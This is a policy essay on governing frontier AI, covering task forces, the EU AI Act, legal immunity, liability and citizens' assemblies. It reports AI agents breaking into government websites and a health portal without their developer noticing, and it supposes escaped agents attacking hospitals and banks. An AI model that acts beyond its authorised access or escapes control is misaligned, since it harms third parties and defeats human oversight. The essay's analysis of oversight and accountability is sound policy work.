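On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

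One of the task force's leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for labs to warn the government early about break-ins and other failures. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate late reports. At its first meeting, though, it discussed no new laws or rules. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

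Early warnings would help officials a great deal, but the Force is not designed to restrain American AI. Trump said its task was to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead, according to iDNES.cz. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with it. The department's task force will mainly coordinate prosecutions and protect American technology from misuse. Its lawyers will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

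Clayton could still give the labs' Authority some of what it lacks. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, he may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows how a public agency supervises a private regulator. But his permission would not make membership compulsory, which would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

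The US government can already stop some uses of a model under other laws, as it did in June, when export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Other countries' governments had no vote on that decision, and the new task force does not give them a vote on such decisions.

### What the EU can do

The EU has the closest thing to international oversight of frontier AI. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member countries and covers developers anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the European market. These developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

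Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about three days. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and examine the model, if necessary through its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $50 billion could pay up to $1.5 billion.

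The Commission can set rules, inspect and stop sales, but these powers depend on the European market. It could order a company to withdraw a chatbot from Europe, but not to halt a training run in Texas. The act also excludes military uses and most research before a model goes on sale. A California lab that used a dangerous model only to speed up its own research would therefore probably be outside the Commission's reach, even though that model could be more important than anything the lab sold.

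Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true of systems on sale in Europe, but a model that escaped from an American test could attack a European hospital even if its developer had never offered it to a European customer.

### A dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China would not have to follow the labs' standards, the White House accord or any EU rules about models it used only at home. The United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. They planned another exchange by November.

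An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped and started attacking Chinese banks, American officials could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and explain how to block the agents. Without that contact, China might assume the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

The dialogue falls well short of oversight. It gives neither country the right to inspect the other's labs, and companies and third countries are not members. It could lead to the agreement on pausing that Forethought's consortium would need, but the governments would first have to agree on how to check that each side had stopped.

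| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Who can stop work | Other countries' say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, as planned | The founding labs | Outside testers, perhaps its own staff | The lab itself | None |
| White House accord | The companies | An auditor each company hires | The company's board | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | No new rules yet | Nobody, but labs report incidents to it | Other agencies, under existing laws | None |
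| EU AI Act | The EU's lawmakers | The AI Office | The Commission, for models on the EU market | 27 member states |
| US-China dialogue | No common rules | Nobody | Each government at home | Only the two governments take part |

### Calls for an international body

On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. This was apparently the appeal to the UN that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The next day, Sam Altman, who reportedly favours an inspectorate like the IAEA, told the Security Council that frontier AI needed both national and international standards.

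Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more specific proposal in October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set standards for containing models that are good at hacking, and to keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep such models off outside networks and let independent overseers check the arrangements. The scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough.

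This would be much easier to set up than MAGIC or Forethought's consortium, because companies would keep their models and states would not have to divide any profits. Countries would also share a strong interest in it, since an escaped model can attack computers anywhere. But the body would need a way to learn about incidents that a company or government preferred to hide. Labs and governments might be especially reluctant to tell rivals about a security hole before fixing it, so the register would probably have to keep new reports confidential for a while.

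Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to get a global agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes leaders will ratify one at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 has an advantage over the September appeal because it includes both the United States and China. However, its leaders normally decide by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding. The G20 also has no inspectors, so states would have to create an inspection body or give the work to an existing one.

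King Charles has brought the companies together as well. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch of ten principles, which include keeping humans in control of AI. The principles may encourage better behaviour, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

### Access to markets as leverage

Middle powers (countries with large economies but no leading AI lab) could agree, without waiting for the United States and China, to admit AI products only from companies that follow common safety rules. The EU already does a version of this, and Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and others could set the same condition for their markets.

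Suppose a developer has $100 billion in annual sales, including $25 billion from such a coalition, and the coalition requires three months of independent tests before release. The developer would lose $10 billion a year to competitors if it delayed its models everywhere, but $2.5 billion if it delayed them only in the coalition's countries. It would therefore release the models immediately in the United States and later in the coalition. The rule would protect the coalition's customers from some faulty products, but it would not slow development.

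The coalition could set a stricter rule and exclude any company that released an untested model anywhere. The developer would then lose $10 billion by waiting or $25 billion by leaving, so it would probably wait. A single country with $2 billion of the sales could not make the developer wait, because it would leave. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide spread of European rules through companies' own choices. The effect works only when a company finds one global standard cheaper than several.

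The stricter rule would also be more likely to provoke the United States. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. If the developer left, the coalition's businesses would lose access to its models, and that loss would hurt more as the models improved. The coalition would therefore have more leverage if it acted soon, before its members depended heavily on the products they were threatening to exclude.

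### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November OpenAI proposed shared limits on what AI systems should be capable of. These would address the danger more directly than the compute limits in Forethought's treaty or MAGIC. As training methods improve, dangerous models can be trained with less compute, so a fixed compute limit gradually stops covering them. A limit on the ability to automate AI research, for example, would still apply to a model however little compute it took to train.

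Capabilities are much harder to measure than compute. An inspector can count chips and estimate how long they ran, but has to test a model to find out what it can do. By then, the developer may already have crossed the limit. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks on its own might complete 60 per cent with better software tools. If the limit were 50 per cent, a lab could score below it by not looking for those tools.

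The labs would therefore need a common set of tests and a tester who didn't work for any of them. They would also need to run the tests often during training and agree in advance on a safety margin below the limit. A Standards Authority with its own laboratory could do this for American companies that chose to join. For China to accept the same limit, its government would have to trust the test results for American models and let someone it did not control test Chinese ones.

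## Who can hold such a body to account

A tester that both the US and Chinese governments trusted could establish what a model can do, but someone else would have to judge how a consortium had used that knowledge and be able to act on that judgement.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum need not impose these itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot issue binding orders, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on a minister.

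By this definition, much of what AI companies offer the public isn't accountability. A published safety report may be useful, but no particular forum has to examine it. A consultation lets people speak before a decision but doesn't make the company answer for it afterwards, as accountability requires.

In the invented consortium of five states and three companies, four groups might want an explanation.

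| Group | Where it can ask questions | What it can do about a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | The board | Vote against the managers, withhold money or leave |
| The companies' shareholders | Shareholder meetings and courts | Replace or sue directors, or sell their shares |
| People the consortium injures | A court, if one will hear them | Win damages |
| People to whom it has promised benefits | Often nowhere | Protest, or ask their government to |

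Member states have the best access, but only those with enough votes can do much to hold the managers to account. State D can question the managers at every board meeting, but it cannot dismiss them with only 5 per cent of the votes. A citizen of State D has even less influence because she must first persuade her government.

Shareholders mostly want a good return. If a company agreed to a six-month delay for safety reasons, they might punish it for behaving well.

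People harmed by such a body, and people meant to receive its benefits, have neither votes nor shares in it. They depend on the courts, which often cannot hear claims against international organisations.

### Why courts turn claims away

States normally give an international organisation immunity from suit, so courts cannot hear a case against it, however strong the evidence. There is good reason for this, since if American judges could order a nine-country consortium to change its rules or hand over its files, the United States would gain a power over the other eight members that no treaty had given it.

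An organisation with immunity should offer injured people another way to settle their claims, but those people may get very little from it. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed roughly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN later apologised and asked governments for $400 million to help Haiti, but received only a small fraction of that.

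The UN has almost complete immunity from lawsuits under its own treaty. Governments have less, because many countries let people sue a foreign government over its commercial activities. An AI consortium would sell services, as a company does, and answer to governments, as the UN does, so its founders would have to decide which rule it followed.

### A private company under Intelsat's protection

PanAmSat owned the first commercial international communications satellite outside Intelsat. It sued Comsat, Intelsat's American member, under antitrust law. It alleged that Comsat and other members had passed a resolution to boycott competing systems, had set prices without regard to cost, and had delayed the consultations that a new system had to complete.

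In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided that Comsat was immune for anything it did as a signatory of Intelsat. The relevant agreement was unclear because it protected the "representatives" of governments and signatories without mentioning the signatories themselves. But the judges thought it would be odd to protect Intelsat, its member governments and the individual delegates but not the company that sent one of them. They also doubted that Congress would tell Comsat to follow government instructions at Intelsat and then let competitors sue it for doing so.

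Comsat had no such protection when it sold American carriers access to the satellites, and the judges let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint to cover that business. They warned that the result would depend on the role in which Comsat had acted, not on whether it had acted alone or with other members.

PanAmSat's second attempt also failed. It wanted to use the boycott resolution as evidence, but in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), the Second Circuit agreed with the trial court that PanAmSat could neither base its claims on the resolution nor demand documents about it. The trial court had found the remaining evidence too weak. Comsat's immunity in one role therefore made it harder to prove claims about its other role.

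An AI company could be in the same position. Its delegate might vote to deny a competitor access to chips, and the next day its sales staff might offer that competitor's customers a discount. The competitor could sue over the discount, but might not be able to show the jury the vote, which would explain why the company offered it.

Congress eventually changed the law after a U.S. Senate report argued that Comsat had to become a normal commercial company. The resulting provision, in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, ended Comsat's immunity as a signatory for anything it did after 17 March 2000. Comsat stayed immune when carrying out specific written instructions from the U.S. government. If it lost a case over its conduct as a signatory, it would pay only a share of the damages equal to its share of Intelsat.

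If a court had awarded $300 million when Comsat owned 20 per cent of Intelsat, Comsat would have paid $60 million. The plaintiff would have had to seek the other $240 million from Intelsat or its foreign members, which might have been immune. The written-instruction rule is worth copying in an AI treaty because it encourages a company to get the government's instructions in writing. The limit on damages is harder to defend because the injured party must bear whatever it cannot collect from the others.

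### A lender and a power station

In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. The loan agreement required the plant's owner to meet environmental standards. Local people said the plant had damaged their health, environment and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without making sure the owner met the standards. The IFC's ombudsman criticised its supervision but could not order it to compensate anyone. The residents sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters.

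A 1945 US law gives international organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. The International Finance Corporation argued that this meant the nearly complete immunity governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one in February 2019 (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). It held that organisations have only the immunity governments have today, which includes an exception for commercial activity. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, point out that the ruling reversed decades of precedent.

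The ruling settled which test applied, but not whether the residents could pass it. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit decided that they could not. The residents had to show that they were suing over commercial activity in the United States, and they pointed to the IFC's lending decisions in Washington. The judges found that the core of the complaint was in India, because paying out the loan would not have been wrong if the plant had not operated there and injured people. They relied on an earlier case in which buying a rail pass in the United States was not enough to let a traveller sue there over an injury at an Austrian station.

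In August 2021 the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote on whether to rehear it. SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* records that the Supreme Court refused a second appeal in April 2022. After seven years, no court had decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

The 2019 decision therefore matters most to people who deal with an organisation inside the United States, such as a supplier with an unpaid bill. It is much less useful to people abroad who are harmed by something the organisation funded.

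### A model that causes damage in a non-member country

Suppose an AI consortium has its headquarters in Washington and runs its model in a data centre in Virginia. A customer pays to have the model's agents test the security of the customer's network. The agents go beyond their instructions and shut down hospital computers in a country that never joined, injuring patients and causing $300 million in total damage. An American developer trained the model under contract and owns 10 per cent of the consortium.

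| Whom the hospitals and patients sue | Where | For what | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium | United States | Running the model carelessly | Immunity, unless the core of the case is commercial activity in the United States |
| The consortium | Their own country | The same, under local law | Collecting the money |
| The developer | United States | Careless testing or a defective product | It may share the consortium's immunity, or the judge may think the trial belongs abroad |
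| The customer | Its home country or theirs | Using the agents carelessly | It may be unable to pay |
| The US government | United States | Supervising the consortium badly | American law bars claims over injuries suffered abroad |
| Other member states | Those states' courts | The consortium's debts | Members usually do not owe them |

The hospitals would have a better case against the consortium than the Indian residents had against the IFC, because the consortium ran the model itself, for money, in the United States. The consortium would reply that the injuries happened abroad, and no settled rule determines which fact should count for more. The appeals court in the Indian case stressed that its decision was limited to that complaint. If the consortium had instead licensed the weights to a local company that ran them badly, its position would be much more like the IFC's, and the hospitals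 would probably lose. A treaty that gave the consortium the UN's level of immunity would end either case immediately.

The injured country never promised the consortium immunity, so that country's courts might hear the claim. But the consortium may own nothing there. An American court would then have to decide whether to enforce their judgment and whether the consortium's American property was protected from seizure.

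Suing the developer may work better. Under *Alpha Lyracom*, a company has a good claim to immunity when it acts as a member of the organisation, but training a model for a fee looks more like ordinary business. The judge could still rule that the case should be tried in the injured country. American judges ruled this way after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and the company settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. If a law limited the developer's liability to its share of the consortium, as Comsat's was, the hospitals could get at most $30 million from the developer.

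Governments are even harder to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that people injured abroad cannot sue the US government for negligence, even if American officials made the mistake at home. The other member governments could rely on the case of the International Tin Council, a treaty body that tried to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers about £900 million. Britain's highest court decided that the creditors could not make the member states pay, although those states later settled for much less.

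The injured country could also raise the matter with the members through diplomacy. The International Court of Justice could hear its case only against a state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and could not hear a case against the consortium.

### Agreeing in advance to pay

The consortium's founders could waive its immunity in the treaty, but they would need to write the waiver carefully. The IFC's founding treaty already says that people may bring actions against it, but the D.C. Circuit decided in 2017 that this did not cover the Indian residents. American courts read such a clause to allow only suits that help an organisation do its work. The IFC benefits from letting banks sue, because a bank will not lend to it without being able to sue for repayment, but it gets no similar benefit from letting a power station's neighbours sue.

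A waiver of immunity for an AI consortium should therefore explicitly mention injured outsiders, name a court that will hear their claims, and cover contractors. The consortium should also have insurance or a reserve to compensate those outsiders.

The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects offers a stronger model. A state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. An international organisation can accept the same duty. If the organisation does not pay within six months, the injured state can claim from those of its members that have joined the convention, and each is liable for the whole sum. Under a similar rule, the hospitals' government could claim the $300 million without proving that anyone had made a mistake.

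However, only governments can make claims under the space convention, so a patient whose government preferred to stay on good terms with the consortium would get nothing. Small members would also be nervous. New Zealand, which might own about 0.2 per cent of Forethought's proposed consortium, could be billed for the entire $300 million and have to recover all but its own share from larger members. A reserve would make this unlikely, but no reserve could cover a worldwide catastrophe.

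### What complaint panels have changed

People who cannot sue may still be able to complain. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people who think a Bank project has harmed them, or probably will, can complain to the three-member panel. If the Bank's board agrees, the panel investigates whether staff followed the Bank's own policies, and the board decides what to do about the findings. The panel cannot award compensation.

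The early cases of the World Bank's Inspection Panel show both the use and the limits of complaints to such a body. The first complaint concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. In 2000 the panel criticised a plan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in a part of Qinghai, China, where Tibetans and Mongols already lived. China then withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the scheme itself. The complaint changed what the Bank did but did not protect the existing residents from their own government.

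In *Accountability in Global Governance* (2015), the political scientist Mark Buntaine found that complaints could make the Bank more cautious about environmentally risky lending, especially where powerful donor governments already shared the complainants' concerns. This is encouraging for the Bank's later projects, but less so for people already harmed or whose complaint annoys a major donor. The IFC's ombudsman agreed with much of what the residents of Gujarat said, but they still felt they had to go to court.

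A similar panel could tell the hospitals whether the consortium had skipped a test that its own policy required. The consortium could protect itself by writing vague policies, since a breach of a promise to test "appropriately" is hard to prove. The consortium's treaty should therefore set specific tests and let the panel investigate without the board's permission. Investigations at the Bank often take a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model.

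### Which partner made the mistake

In the hospital case, the developer could say it had delivered a safe model and the consortium had given its agents too much freedom. The consortium could blame the customer's instructions. The governments on the board could say they had relied on the developer's tests. Each might be partly right, and an outsider without access to their records could spend years trying to find out who was most to blame.

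Treaties on nuclear accidents deal with this by making the operator of a power station responsible to the public for all the damage, whichever partner caused it. An AI treaty could make the consortium responsible in the same way, so the hospitals would need to sue only one body. The treaty could then let the consortium recover money from its partners.

But a developer that victims cannot sue may become less careful. The consortium could write penalties into its contract with the developer, but it might not want to enforce them if only one company could train its models. The nuclear treaties also generally let countries limit how much the operator must pay. Governments would probably want a similar limit for AI, so victims might have a simpler claim but receive less money.

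### Inspectors who need the companies

A forum cannot judge conduct it doesn't know about. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) gives recent examples. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC, which OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Görgen is a strong critic of the labs, but the delay alone is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own reports.

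The companies' knowledge also gives them authority. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, cites the argument that governments have left so much AI governance to companies because the companies have presented themselves as the only ones who understand the technology well enough. The companies' claim is hard to resist because it is partly true. An inspectorate has to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

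Independent auditors with continuous access to the computers' activity records would clearly improve on reports that companies write themselves. The labs have promised outside evaluators this sort of access. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) object that evaluators who are hired by the labs and use the labs' own definitions of risk will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. An AI consortium could meet part of this objection by letting an outside body choose and pay the auditors.

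It could also bar inspectors from moving straight to a developer. The World Bank's panel members serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank again. Suppose an AI inspector could earn $1 million a year at a developer but must first spend two years in a university job that pays $200,000 a year. The ban costs her $1.6 million, so the inspectorate would have to pay her an extra $320,000 in each year of a five-year term to make up for it. For 50 inspectors this comes to $16 million a year, which a consortium with $100 billion of capital could easily afford.

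Governments may dislike paying inspectors several times what their ministers earn. Inspectors would also fall behind if they spent too long away from frontier research, and auditors can miss whatever the activity records leave out. The consortium should therefore protect employees who report problems and let outside researchers, such as those at Transluce, investigate its systems without fear of being sued.

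### When the largest investor is also the judge

If voting power depends on how much money each member contributes, the members that gain most from a decision also judge whether it was a good one. In the hypothetical consortium, States A and B hold 55 per cent of the votes. If they ignored an inspector's warning and something went wrong, they could vote against an inquiry.

Seats for recipient countries, like those on Gavi's board, would let others ask questions. But without enough votes, State E could only raise objections at meetings. The consortium could keep allocating votes by capital for budgets and training runs, but give each state one vote on whether to open an inquiry or publish an audit. States C, D and E could then order an inquiry together, although they contributed only 15 per cent of the capital. State A might accept this more readily than one vote per state on everything,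 because it would still control the project.

But State E might be afraid to use its vote. If its hospitals and schools relied on the consortium's models, State A could hint that access might become slower or more expensive. A secret ballot would help a little, but with five voters State A could probably guess how State E voted. A recipient government may also care less about the people the project harms than about keeping it, as China did in Qinghai.

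Research on mixed boards gives some reason for caution. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the research group MSI Integrity, examined 40 bodies in which companies set standards together with campaigners and sometimes governments. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account or getting redress for people whose rights companies had violated. Only 13 per cent had any affected people on their governing bodies. The group thought such bodies could still help the different sides learn from each other and build trust.

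*Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2016) reviews research on more than 300 such partnerships, many of them between governments and companies. More than a third were inactive or had no measurable output. Neither study compares similar organisations with and without mixed boards, so they cannot show that the boards caused the poor results. But they suggest that bringing companies and their critics together achieves little unless the critics have some power.

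### Promises to people who signed nothing

Under the rules of the invented consortium, State E was due $1.2 billion in a good year, and the board could cancel the payment. State E could protest as a member, but the families expecting the money would have no contract with the consortium, and a treaty normally gives enforceable rights to the states that signed it, not to their citizens.

A contract can sometimes give rights to people who did not sign it. The residents of Gujarat claimed such rights under the IFC's loan agreement, arguing that its environmental conditions were there for their benefit. The American courts dismissed this claim along with the others because they had no jurisdiction, so they never decided whether it was right.

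The consortium could make its promise easier to enforce by appointing a trustee for the recipients. The treaty could require the consortium to pay the trustee the tenth of its profits set aside for sharing before members received anything, and let the trustee take a missed payment to arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The consortium would also have to waive the immunity of its bank accounts, or the trustee could win the arbitration and still not get paid.

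A trustee can enforce a promise of a tenth of the profits much more easily than a promise of "fair access". To make access enforceable, the treaty would have to specify how many people could use which model, at what price and how quickly. Even then, if the consortium cut off access, money could not fully compensate a clinic that had come to depend on the service. A trustee could hold a copy of an older model's weights and release it to State E in that case, but this would be safe only if the model was not dangerous.

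The trustee would need a forum too. If member states chose the trustee, it might be reluctant to take them to arbitration. If State E's government chose it, the money might reach that government's supporters first. The recipients' governments and independent charities could each choose some of the trustees and require a yearly audit. That would slow payments, but families would be less likely to lose them altogether.

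### Letting randomly chosen citizens judge

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-stage process that would end in a global assembly. The big AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the resulting draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and the global assembly could approve, change or replace the draft.

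Parts of this have already worked on a smaller scale. In 2022 Meta organised online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a model. That model gave less biased answers in some areas than the company's standard version.

Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered in the first stage might not be representative, and that the companies' own models would summarise what they said. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found frontier models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process. She concedes that no court could enforce the result, but expects it to gain authority over decades,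 like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She suggests that those who refuse to take part be excluded from joint research or preferential chip supplies.

In Bovens's terms, this is mostly participation, because it gives people a say before decisions are made. An assembly could become a forum for accountability if it also met afterward. It might question the consortium's directors every year, read the audits and publish a verdict that the board had to answer. If the lottery covered the five states in the invented consortium, about 600 of the 1,000 members would come from State E, which has no votes on the board. The assembly should probably also include people from countries outside the consortium, since their hospitals can suffer damage too.

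An assembly would be poorly suited to handling an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* explains that emergencies often need a fast response, diagnosing a technical fault takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. These objections are much weaker a few months later, when the assembly would judge whether the directors had followed their rules and told the truth.

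The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that much of the research on AI and democracy concentrates on these temporary, randomly chosen groups, and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics and how they shape what people do together. Relying on temporary groups is a serious problem for accountability because an assembly disbands, whereas a trade union or a patients' association can follow a consortium for years and remember what it promised. A permanent staff could help, but it would then have a lot of influence over what the assembly's members heard.

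An assembly also needs some way to impose consequences. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select three constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave. AI companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The consortium's members could likewise agree to stop buying its services if it ignored an assembly's findings, but this would be difficult because they would be boycotting a company they owned.

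Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers an encouraging local precedent. In 1976 the city had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different species. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. The board held hearings for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). Biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, partly because they knew the rules.

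But the residents' recommendations mattered because the city council could turn them into law and Harvard could not easily move. A global assembly would need the country with the data centres to agree in advance to act on its findings. That country would probably be the consortium's largest investor and have the most to lose from a critical verdict.
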